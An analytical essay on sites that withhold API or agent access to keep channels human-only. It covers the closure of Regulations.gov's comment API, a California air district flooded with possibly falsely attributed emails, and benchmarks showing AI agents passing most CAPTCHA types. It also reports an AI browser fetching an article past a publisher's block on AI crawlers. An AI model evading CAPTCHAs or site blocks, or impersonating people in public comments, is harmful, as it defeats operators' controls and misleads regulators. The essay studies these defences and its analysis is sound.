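# Refusing API and agent access to keep some online channels for people

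## APIs, screens and the ways a site can shut software out

Many online services can be used in two ways. People use the graphical interface, which is the pages, buttons and forms shown on a screen. Software can use an application programming interface (API), which accepts structured requests instead of clicks. Programmatic access means any use of a service by software, whether through an API or by automating the pages. Some operators refuse it for certain actions by offering no API, closing the one they had, or forbidding automation in their terms. They often do this because they want only people to take those actions. AI agents that can operate ordinary web pages have made it harder to assume that a person is using the graphical interface.

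A person who wants to comment on a government agency's proposed rule can open the agency's web page, type a name and a few paragraphs into a form, and press the submit button. A program that uses an API doesn't load the page. It sends the agency's server one message with labelled fields for the rule's number, the commenter's name and the text, and the server returns a receipt. The same code can file a thousand comments. A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen or page and clicks and types to complete a task. Its user explains in a sentence or two what she objects to, and the agent fills in and submits the same form a person would use. The agency receives the same kind of record as it would from a person.

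### How an agent works a page

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the procedure as a loop. The developer's program sends the model a task in plain language. The model returns one or more actions, such as a click, typing, a scroll or a request for a screenshot. The program carries these out in order in a browser or a virtual machine, then sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no further action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the same cycle the "agent loop" and notes that it runs without input from the user. For the comment form, the first screenshot might show only the top of the agency's page, so the model returns a scroll. The second shows the form, and the model returns a click on the name box followed by typing. The job ends some turns later, when the model receives a screenshot of the confirmation page.

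Nothing in this loop uses the agency's API. The agent needs a page that displays and buttons that respond, which the site must already provide for people. Offering a graphical interface but no API for a given action may be called a screen-only restriction. It keeps out programs that need a structured interface, but it keeps out a computer-use agent only if the agent can't operate the page well enough. OpenAI warns developers that computer use can reach "the same sites, forms, and workflows that a person can" and tells them to treat this as a security boundary. The same reach also appeals to business customers. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI designed the model to spare developers a separate API integration for every application.

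Screen scraping, in which software reads data from pages meant for people, often while logged in with a customer's password, has been around for decades, much longer than these models. But someone had to write a scraper for each site, and a redesign could break it, whereas an agent can work from a goal and a view of the page.

The usual test of how well agents use a computer is OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop and web software, where a script checks the computer's final state after the agent stops. According to Steel.dev, which tracks such benchmarks, the original paper reported a success rate of 72.36% for people and 12.24% for the best model of the time. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies results verified by the benchmark's maintainers, gives 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on August 1, 2026. A year earlier, the best model working alone scored 43.9%.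 The top entry of any kind, at 90.2%, is an agentic framework, which XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* defines as one or more models organised into a fixed workflow. This one could also run code.

The gap between 86 and 72 should be treated with some caution, because the human figure comes from the original benchmark and the model's figure from a single run on the verified version. Steel.dev advises readers to check such details before accepting a claim of human-level performance. The numbers do support the narrower claim that a leading agent now finishes ordinary computer tasks about as reliably as the people in the original test. It still makes mistakes along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) broke over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and found that Claude Opus 5, which scored 83.4% on OSWorld, reached 75.7% on the finer measure. The failures that models showed included misplaced clicks.

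Longer tasks are harder still for agents, but agents are no longer too clumsy to fill out a form of ordinary length. Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. On the offline part, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 72.6%, a score that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. A comment form is a much smaller job. OpenAI's launch demonstrations included a US income tax form and an appointment at a motor vehicle office, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model fills out forms and moves across web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026).

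### What a message from a person may show

A human-only channel is one whose readers value its messages because they believe each one came from a person. Examples include public comments, product reviews and survey answers. That belief combines three separate beliefs, and different channels depend on different ones.

The reader may believe that a real person holds the view in a message, or bought the kettle it reviews. The reader may also believe that fifty messages come from fifty people, and that each person spent attention on what they wrote. A legislator who receives a hundred letters that people plainly sat down to write learns how much the writers care, as well as what they argue.

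A public comment can come from a real person without being that person's only comment or having taken much attention, and this was true long before AI. A man who types forty comments by hand under forty names spends a good deal of attention but appears to be forty people. A supporter who presses "send" on a campaign group's form letter is a real person commenting once, but has spent perhaps ten seconds on it. A woman who tells an agent to object to the rule on her behalf is using delegation, which means authorising an agent to act in a person's name within stated limits. She is a real person, and if she does this once, she has commented once. Whether she spent attention depends on whether she thought about the rule and read the draft, and the agency cannot tell that from the text.

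A ban on software fits some channels better than others. A ticket seller with a limit of four seats per buyer needs to stop one person from buying as several, but hardly cares whether buyers make the purchase themselves. An agent that buys four seats for one fan doesn't undermine the limit. A psychologist running a survey needs the respondent's own answers, so an agent that fills it in spoils the data even if the respondent is real, answers only once and gave full permission.

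A screen-only restriction never tested any of the three directly. It relied on forms being awkward for a program to fill in but easy enough for a person, so most of what came through a form had taken somebody a few minutes.

### Crawlers and agents

Sites developed many of their current barriers in response to crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and download their pages, usually in bulk. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites industry analyses that attribute roughly 50 to 70% of website traffic to automated crawlers, and anecdotal reports of AI crawlers overwhelming small sites. The paper distinguishes crawlers that gather training data, crawlers that index pages for AI search engines, and crawlers that fetch a page when a user asks an assistant a question.

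Software that fetches pages for a particular user only reads them, but it is already closer to a person running an errand than to bulk collection. A computer-use agent can also submit forms, book and buy. It loads perhaps a dozen pages for one user, so server load is mostly not a concern. Copying is less of a concern too, but a new one is who is speaking or paying. A site owner could reasonably want to treat bulk crawlers, fetchers and agents differently, but many rules don't. The sample rules that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the usual format have a single instruction blocking both GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for a particular user.

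A site that wants to treat software differently from people must first tell them apart. The usual clue is the user-agent string, a short text in which a browser or program identifies itself to the site, sometimes falsely. A well-behaved crawler sends its own name, but an agent working inside a browser may send the browser's. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) found that a site could not distinguish the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser from a person using ordinary Chrome. When asked for one magazine article, the standard ChatGPT interface reported that the publisher had blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Atlas retrieved the text, partly because the block did not detect Atlas.

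Agent identification is any scheme by which an agent shows a site that it is an agent and whose agent it is. Newer schemes add a cryptographic signature so that the site can verify that identity.

### The barriers, from a request to a proof

The mildest way for a site to shut software out is to ask crawlers to stay away, using a file called robots.txt at the top of the site. Martijn Koster devised this method, the Robots Exclusion Protocol, in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later set it out as an internet standard. The file lists crawlers by name and, under each name, the paths that the crawler may or may not visit. A crawler looks for its own name, falls back on a general group if there is one, and follows the most specific line that matches the path. If nothing matches, the crawler may visit. *RFC 9309* states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization"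 and directs owners who want control to real security measures such as a login.

Robots.txt stops crawlers only if their operators choose to comply, and a fair number do. Liu and colleagues tested compliance on sites they set up themselves. Of the eight named AI crawlers whose behaviour they could establish, seven obeyed the file, including ChatGPT-User, and ByteDance's Bytespider did not. Meta made no promise that the crawler that fetches pages for its own assistant would comply. Site owners also need to know about the file to use it. Over 10% of the popular sites in the study had disallowed AI crawlers, but 59% of the 203 professional artists the researchers surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. The file has little bearing on computer-use agents, because it was designed for crawlers and an agent in a browser may never look at it.

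A site can also forbid automated use altogether in its terms of service. The threat of legal action deters an identifiable company with assets and a legal department, but does little against an anonymous operator. The terms work only if the site can find out who broke them and a court is willing to enforce them. A clause against "robots" written with crawlers in mind may or may not cover an agent that a customer has switched on in her own browser.

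A platform can also withhold its API or charge for it, and either step works without a lawsuit. If the API closes, a developer who needs thousands of records an hour in a stable format has no alternative. If the platform sells keys, it knows who each developer is and can revoke a key for misbehavior. Platforms often refuse software in general but grant some of it approved access on their own terms, often for a fee. These measures depend on the site's pages being a poor substitute for the API. That is still true for bulk work, but the benchmark scores above suggest that it is no longer true for posting one comment or making one purchase.

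A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. It blocks high volumes of requests from people and software alike, so the site doesn't need to tell them apart. However, the site must be able to attribute requests to one source, such as an account or a network address. A rate limit won't stop an agent that files one comment for one user, because the agent makes no more requests than the user would.

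Bot detection tries to infer from a visitor's technical traits and behaviour whether it is software. Liu and colleagues describe methods from simple rules about network addresses and user-agent strings to browser fingerprinting, which examines the combined technical features of a visitor's browser. When a site classifies a visitor as a crawler, it can return an error, show a test, or serve fake content. In their measurements, blocking by intermediary services such as Cloudflare gave stronger protection than robots.txt, though the services' lists of AI crawlers were incomplete.

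Sites can struggle to distinguish AI agents from both people and scrapers. CJR points out that a site that blocks AI browsers may also shut out people, because both appear in its logs as normal Chrome sessions. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* that an agent on a legitimate errand for one user can be "wrongly detected" as a scraper.

A CAPTCHA is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. It stops only programs that cannot do the task, so it depends on tasks that people still do better, and these are getting scarce. OpenAI's guide already allows an agent to solve a CAPTCHA if it asks the user immediately beforehand. The guide also requires confirmation before the agent posts or submits anything in the user's name, or completes a payment. These confirmations let a person decide whether the action goes ahead, but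 the agent's developer builds them in, and the site has no way to enforce them.

Identity checks are the strongest barrier. A site can ask for a phone number, a bank card or a passport before it opens an account, which makes it harder for one person to open several. But these checks reduce privacy, and some people have no suitable document. A personhood credential is a proposed way to protect privacy by proving digitally that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Both kinds of check depend on an issuer that the site can trust and on holders who do not lend or sell their documents or credentials. They show that a real person opened the account and, if the issuer gives each person only one document or credential, they can limit each person to one account. Someone who passes the check can still hand the account to an AI agent, so neither kind shows who is using it afterwards.

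## Regulations.gov: closing the API for public comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires US federal agencies to publish a proposal and let anyone comment on it before they issue or change a regulation. More than 200 agencies use Regulations.gov for this, a website run by the General Services Administration (GSA). For about four and a half years, approved organisations could file comments for their supporters through the site's API. In August 2025, GSA closed that API to everyone except federal agencies. Members of the public who comment on the site now have to use its web form.

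An agency has to consider the comments and respond to them, but it doesn't have to follow the majority. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. GSA's *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2021) describes the agencies' task as picking out the "reliable and substantial" ones. For example, a pharmacist who shows that small pharmacies cannot meet a proposed deadline gives the agency something to answer, while ten thousand copies of a letter calling the deadline unfair add only one argument.

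When a comment makes an argument, it doesn't matter much whether software wrote or delivered it, since a correct point about costs is correct whoever makes it. It matters more when a comment reports an experience, because the agency then relies on the person being real. The number of comments also has influence that the law doesn't give it. Marcum and Haddad (2026) observe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that reporters quote it as a measure of public interest. Marcum and Paine, who both handled comments in federal jobs, accept that a high count can be a rough indicator of public feeling.

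### The 2017 fakes and the design that followed

The best-known case of fake comments happened on a different system, the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) own site. In 2017, before chatbots could write a passable letter, the FCC received 22 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Investigators later found that around 18 million were fake, according to Fast Company's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). One college student submitted millions, and half a million came from Russian email addresses. New York's attorney general fined "lead generator" companies that had together impersonated millions of real people.

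Bulk submission also had a legitimate use in the same proceeding. 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder for The Public to Comment* reports that Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, gathered more than 1.6 million comments and sent them to the FCC in one day through an API. Blocking all bulk submissions would have stopped this campaign as well as the impersonators.

When GSA launched a new version of Regulations.gov in February 2021, it said that it had not been possible to tell where comments came from and that many had come from bots (GSA, 2021). The new version gave individuals and organisations separate ways to comment. Individuals used a web form protected by reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, which GSA said would admit only "real people". They could still comment anonymously. Organisations that collected comments from their members could apply to use the comment API.

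According to GSA's documentation, an organisation that wanted to submit comments through the API had to register for a key, a code that identifies the sender of each request, and then give the help desk its name, address, phone number and tax ID. GSA used these details to check that the organisation existed and was who it claimed to be. The organisation's own comment page had to link to the proposed rule and to the same terms and privacy notice that people saw on Regulations.gov. The organisation also had to certify that it had gathered the comments lawfully and that, to the best of its knowledge, they represented "comments from real persons". It also had to promise not to submit comments of its own under invented or stolen identities. GSA could disable the key of anyone who broke these terms.

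The API accepted up to 50 requests a minute and 500 an hour. At that rate, one key could send 12,000 comments a day, and Fight for the Future's 1.6 million would have taken more than four months. But the limit applied to submissions, and one submission could include a file of several people's comments and a field stating how many. Comments sent through the API did not appear on the site until the agency approved them.

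GSA thus checked the organisation and relied on it to vouch for its supporters. A careless or dishonest group could still submit names without consent, and the phrase "to the best of its knowledge" left it some room for excuses. But if a woman found a comment under her name that she had never written, GSA could trace it to the organisation whose API key had sent it. For bulk comments, this made the API more accountable than the web form, which left no comparable trail because commenters could omit their names and GSA did not verify the names they gave.

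### The closure in August 2025

On Monday, August 11, 2025, GSA emailed the organisations it had approved. The email, which circulated online as *Regulations.gov API* (2025), said that "as of Friday" only federal agencies with approved uses could use the POST method. POST requests send data to a server, so outside organisations could no longer file comments through the API, though they could still use it to read comments and documents. GSA apologised for giving no advance notice and said that groups and their supporters could still use the web form.

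Sources give different dates for the closure because the email doesn't specify which Friday. Public Citizen's *Trump Quietly Removes Public Comment Tool* and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) give August 8. Common Dreams and 404 Media give August 15, the Friday after the email. The apology for the lack of notice fits August 8 better, but the email uses the future tense, which fits August 15.

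The email gave no reason for the change, and GSA did not reply when 404 Media asked for comment. On September 5 the Center for Reproductive Rights, an advocacy group, filed a *Request Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2025), asking for internal messages about the decision and a list of any users GSA had exempted. The group had been urging supporters to comment on a Veterans Affairs rule about reproductive health services, and the API closed in the middle of that comment period. The group's tracking page, *GSA FOIA* (2025), lists the request as under administrative appeal.

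Katie Tracy of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the closure an attempt by the Trump administration to silence people who object to deregulation. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future told 404 Media that it seemed aimed "exclusively at reducing the amount of public engagement". 404 Media connected the closure to two presidential orders, one of which tells agencies to skip the comment process where they can. The orders make the accusation more plausible, but they don't mention the API, and nobody has produced a document linking them to the closure.

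GSA's reason for closing the API remains unknown. Fraud prevention, the obvious innocent explanation, is a weak one because the closure removed a safeguard as well as a convenience. GSA had introduced the API partly to make bulk comments traceable. A sudden security problem might explain the haste, but GSA hasn't reported one.

GSA's own material also leaves it slightly unclear whether the closure still stands. GSA told key holders that it was updating its references to the tool, yet a copy of its documentation stored almost a year later, on August 4, 2026, still included instructions for applying for a key and submitting comments. The page is probably outdated, because a company that had built its software around the API told customers in February 2026 that the site no longer accepted automatic submissions, and GSA has not announced that it reopened the API.

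### Copying and pasting instead

Advocacy groups used the API to run their comment campaigns. Skerry explains in *No Comment*, an article for Public Citizen, that an expert organisation drafts a template and its software lets each supporter revise the text and submit it in her own name. The supporter doesn't have to find the rule on Regulations.gov or write about it from scratch. 404 Media found that a commenter using the government's site had to locate the rule by name or docket number (the docket is the agency's file for a rule), open the form, enter personal details and pass a CAPTCHA. Ken Mickles, Fight for the Future's chief technology officer, compared the new experience to getting a link and "instructions on how to fill out your taxes".

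More than 120 groups signed a letter asking GSA to restore the tool, Skerry reports. Their main argument was that ordinary people would drop out, since most have never heard of the site, while companies have lobbyists and lawyers who know it. Tracy added that the people and small businesses who most need help with the process often have the most distinctive things to tell an agency. If she is right, the closure keeps out some useful information along with the duplicates. The argument is stronger for a supporter who would have added two sentences about her own clinic than for those who send a template unchanged, because the agency can read the template's points in any other copy.

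Groups improvised for the first few months. In a December 2025 exchange between users of campaign software, *How are people submitting comment period comments*, Sally Heaven wrote that some nonprofits were downloading their supporters' letters and delivering them themselves. On February 12, 2026, the company behind EveryAction, a widely used advocacy program, announced a more regular procedure, which Frontanes (2026) describes in *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available*. A supporter fills in the campaign's form, sees the prepared text and clicks a "Copy Comment" button. She then follows a link to the correct page on Regulations.gov, where she pastes the text and submits it.

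The procedure saves a supporter from searching for the rule, which was one of the worst parts of using the site directly. It also adds a step at which she may give up, and Frontanes warns customers that it does not guarantee she will complete the submission. The organisation can count the supporters who start but cannot file comments for them.

For the agency, a pasted comment is evidence of slightly more effort than a click on a campaign page was, though the text may be exactly the same. The agency no longer has an automatic record of which organisation sent the comment, because each one now arrives separately through the public form. A computer-use agent can also easily paste text and press a button, so keeping agents out depends heavily on reCAPTCHA, and software has become much better at passing such tests.

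### Comment volumes after the closure

The most visible docket since the closure belongs to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, which proposed changes in 2026 to the rules for federal grants, including research grants. The comment period ended on July 13, and Marcum and Haddad count 164,654 comments posted on the docket. Marcum and Paine calculate that agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year across all rulemaking dockets from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The OMB docket, with no API for public comments, therefore drew about 11% as many comments as all dockets did in an average year from 2016 to 2025.

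A Census Bureau proposal about whom to count in 2030 also received more than 100,000 comments, with the help of organised campaigns. So closing the API has not prevented very large responses. Campaigns with a well-known cause and motivated supporters can evidently get people to fill in the form, or find another permitted way to submit their comments.

These totals don't show whether the closure reduced participation. With the API open, the OMB docket might have drawn 170,000 comments or 400,000. Marcum and Paine find that a small number of dockets attract most comments and that such huge responses are becoming more frequent, so a controversial rule could set a record even while ordinary campaigns shrank. Their last period, 2016 to 2025, combines several years before the API, the whole time it was open and the first months after it closed. A better test would compare similar campaigns before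 and after August 2025, or measure how many people who click "Copy Comment" go on to submit. Small groups deserve particular attention in either test, because their supporters may be less willing to spend ten minutes on an obscure rule.

The comment totals that Regulations.gov displayed are unreliable. News reports put the OMB response at about 500,000, and the site still shows 496,606 comments received, but in July 2026 Marcum and Haddad showed that this counter could be manipulated. The web form asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and added their answer to the public total without checking it. In a test on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

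GSA removed the question on September 4, 2026. On September 10 it relabelled the count to show that it includes unpublished submissions. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their work prompted the fix. GSA left the old totals in place, and comparing received with posted comments shows how misleading those totals can be.

| Docket | Shown as received | Posted | Explanation offered by Marcum and Haddad |
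|---|---:|---:|---|
| OMB, grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Total overstated; true count "over 164K" |
| Bureau of Land Management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Their own test of the flaw |
| Aviation order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Inflation suspected but not proved |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mostly form letters represented by one copy each |

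The last row shows why not every gap should be treated as fraud. The EPA posts one representative letter for thousands of identical ones, and the water rule's comment period was still open after GSA fixed the form. Other agencies may be reviewing comments or may have chosen not to post some. So although the posted figure for OMB is safer to use than the displayed one, it could leave out some real submissions.

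The flaw also bears on the closure because the inflated numbers in the test came through the web form, which was supposed to be for real people. reCAPTCHA could at best establish that a person was submitting the form, not whether that person represented one commenter or 900,000. The API had a field for the same number, but only an organisation that GSA had checked could fill it in.

### 20,000 emails to a California air district

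A dispute in Southern California shows what can happen when an agency has neither an API with conditions nor a protected form. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric heat pumps. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

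A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found from public records that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent of Southern California Gas. He had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article months earlier.

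District staff had their own suspicions. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it.

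Only five of the 172 people contacted replied. Three of them denied sending comments, but the other 167 might have answered either way. People whose names had been misused might have been angry enough to reply, or might have taken an email about an unfamiliar comment for spam. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and Fast Company reports that all four denied sending anything. That sample is also very small, and the Sierra Club had supported the rules. The replies are good evidence that some comments were submitted without consent, but they are too few and possibly too unrepresentative to show how many.

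CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, also denies using AI in this campaign, though the company offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. He had earlier described outreach to more than half a million people from its database. The Los Angeles Times said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline on the reprint. A resident who agreed to an email that software then polished delegated the drafting. The more serious accusation, which doesn't depend on AI, is that someone falsely used the names of residents who never agreed, as the lead generators did in 2017.

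It is similarly hard to establish how much the emails affected the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. But about 250 people also attended the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome.

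Under terms like those of GSA's comment API, CiviClick would have had to identify itself in advance and certify that its comments came from real people. The district would then have known whom to question from the first day. Certification would not have proved that each resident consented, which is what is in dispute. According to Takemura, the district is considering a secure comment portal and more "aggressive" checks of the existing comments. In March 2026, state lawmakers urged California's attorney general to investigate the campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

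### Proposals to verify and label comments

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would check for people more directly by requiring each agency to verify "to the greatest extent possible," at the time of submission, whether a human being submitted an electronic comment. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the bill, and the House Oversight Committee had it on its agenda for July 22, 2026.

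The bill is more accommodating of form letters than the closure was. Its opening describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process". Agencies would have to label them, and could post one copy with the number of matching submissions, much as the EPA already does. The bill would not reopen the comment API, but it would require Congress's audit office to report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how they affect rulemaking.

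The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes mainly from software, including AI, regardless of who submits it. If a retired nurse asked a chatbot to write her objection and then submitted it herself, she would pass the check for a human submitter, though her comment would count as computer-generated. If she wrote every word and asked an agent to file it, her comment would fail the check without counting as computer-generated, even though it would tell the agency more about what she thinks. The bill leaves OMB to issue guidance on how agencies should verify a human submitter, and each agency to decide what to do with computer-generated text.

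The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, is working on the wider problem. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* records a recommendation, adopted in 2021, whose title separates mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. Under that distinction, an EveryAction template is a mass comment with a real signatory, while the allegation against CiviClick concerns false attribution. In April 2026 the Conference sought consultants for a new project on processing comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it published a request for comments on how agencies process public comments.

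## CAPTCHAs: what the tests measure and how far they still work

The comment form on Regulations.gov uses a CAPTCHA to keep software out. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, put the number of commercial websites that use one at more than ten million. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a person judged whether a machine could pass as human, whereas in a CAPTCHA a program is the judge. The best AI models of early 2026 already passed most of the common kinds.

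### A test built on an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. Each school finished with more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. Slashdot had recorded voters' network addresses to prevent repeat voting, but this evidently didn't stop the programs. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), which set out the theory of these tests, uses the poll as its first example.

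The theory behind CAPTCHAs borrows from cryptography. Cryptographers trust a cipher when breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly, such as factoring a very large number. Von Ahn and colleagues used an unsolved AI problem instead. Their definition requires that at least a fraction α of people pass the test with a probability above β, and that any program that passes with a probability above η would solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. Yahoo used one of their tests, which showed a distorted word, to stop programs from registering email accounts in bulk. At the time, programs were worse than people at reading warped letters.

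A CAPTCHA can work even when the gap between people's and programs' pass rates is small, because a site can repeat the test. If people pass 90% of the time and the best program 10%, requiring two passes in a row cuts the program's rate to 1% and people's to 81%. A longer series that allows a few misses rejects fewer people. But the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 10 percentage points takes about 64 times as many rounds as a gap of 80. Few people would complete that many rounds to post a comment, so as software improves, a CAPTCHA may become too tedious to use while it can still distinguish people from programs.

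"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" (2003) anticipated that software would catch up. It observed that most AI problems that researchers had stated precisely, such as chess, had eventually been solved. It considered either outcome a win, because either the test holds or someone has solved a useful problem. The second outcome benefits AI research but doesn't help a site owner whose service is filling up with fake accounts. The paper also pointed out that a puzzle only has to hold for the short time it is on the screen, so a site can switch to a new kind when the old one fails. This works for as long as designers can find new tasks that people do better than software.

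### From distorted words to background scores

According to *CAPTURE* (2025), a benchmark paper, CAPTCHAs first used distorted text, then images, and then tests of behaviour and puzzles that require reasoning. In the best-known image test, visitors see a grid of photographs and click every square that contains, say, a traffic light.

A site usually gets its CAPTCHA from a vendor such as Google. The vendor's widget displays the pictures and the instruction in the visitor's browser, while the correct answer stays on the vendor's server. After the visitor answers, the browser receives a short code called a token and sends it to the site along with the form. The site then checks with the vendor whether the token is from a passed test. This check confirms that somebody passed, but the token doesn't identify them.

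Google began moving reCAPTCHA away from puzzles in 2018. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) dates the shutdown of the first version to April of that year and the launch of version 3 to October 29. Version 3 normally shows the visitor nothing. It scores each visit from the visitor's behaviour and the technical traits of the browser and device. The site decides how to respond to a low score, and might block the visitor, ask for a login or show a puzzle.

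Background scoring is a form of bot detection that no longer fits the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA. Von Ahn and colleagues required the test's code to be public, so that its strength would depend only on the difficulty of the task. A background score depends partly on the vendor keeping its method secret. It spares most people the puzzles, but a person with an unusual browser may get a low score and never find out why. It is also less informative about an agent working in its user's own browser than about a crude script.

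### What the tests ask of people

People don't always pass CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark of 20 types of modern puzzle, human participants succeeded 93.3% of the time. Even workers at commercial solving services get only roughly 80 to 90% right at the first attempt and take from a few seconds to tens of seconds per puzzle, according to earlier measurements that Wang and colleagues cite.

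Averages like these show little about how well people with disabilities do. Von Ahn and colleagues noted at the outset that colour-blind people might do badly on tests that require telling colours apart, and that success could also depend on a person's first language. Under their definition, a designer who sets α at 95% can shut out one person in twenty and still have a valid CAPTCHA. A blind visitor can't do an image grid and needs an audio version, which is no use to someone who is also deaf. A visitor whose hands shake may see where a jigsaw piece belongs but be unable to drop it there.

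The harm a CAPTCHA does by shutting out blind users depends on the site. A shop that turns away a blind customer loses a sale and treats her badly, while a federal agency that does the same excludes her from a procedure the law opens to everyone. She may also have the most to gain from an agent that fills in forms, but a CAPTCHA that works as intended blocks her agent too.

### How well AI models pass

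In late 2025 Wang and colleagues gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types. Using the instructions a person would see, the models averaged 42.3% at the first attempt, and GPT-5, the best of them, reached 59.4%. The researchers called a type broken if the models' average exceeded 40%. Eleven types were broken, and a twelfth was close. A 40% pass rate can be enough because many sites allow several attempts, and a program with that rate has about a 78% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

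The other six stayed below 20%, though one of them, matching a rotated picture, was defeated in a later experiment. The remaining five required the solver to click icons in a set order, place a dot at the end of a path, pick the largest of several regions, add up dice, or select the parts of a picture that contain an object. The models often chose the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out. In one case GPT-5 correctly identified that only the top faces of the dice counted but gave a total of 92 instead of 69. In another it listed the right icons in the right order but chose points 40 to 300 pixels away from them.

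These models only had to look at pictures and return answers. *HLL*, or "Humanity's Last Line of Verification" (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026), tested eight models as agents that had to click, drag and type on a simulated page. The benchmark covers ten types of test. Some are familiar: copying a distorted code, choosing every picture of a given category, dragging a slider or jigsaw piece into place, or finding the patch missing from an image. Others involve clicking icons or photographed objects in order, swapping tiles to restore a picture, rearranging a small board until five pieces line up, and solving logic or arithmetic problems.

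The agents took all ten types of CAPTCHA first on a clean page, then on a page with distracting or deceptive content around the test. Five types also had harder versions. Eight types had a process check, which accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were a plausible way of reaching it.

| Model | Clean page, 10 types | Distracting page, 10 types | Harder versions, 5 types | Process check, 8 types |
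|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer works as a barrier. Four of the eight models copied it correctly every time, and Grok-4 nearly did. Picture grids aren't much better, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both chose the right pictures in 98% of cases. On a clean page, the only type that kept every model below 60% was clicking icons in order, where Opus 4.6 scored 55.5%. The best score on each type is the one that matters, because a site can't count on visitors using an average model. Models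 restored a scrambled picture 25.3% of the time on average, but Opus 4.6 did it 96.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues give no human success rate. The nearest comparison is the 93.3% human success rate in *Open CaptchaWorld*, which used different puzzles. If people did about as well on HLL's tests, they would score only a few points higher than Opus 4.6 does on a clean page. With so small a gap, repeating the test would not make it effective.

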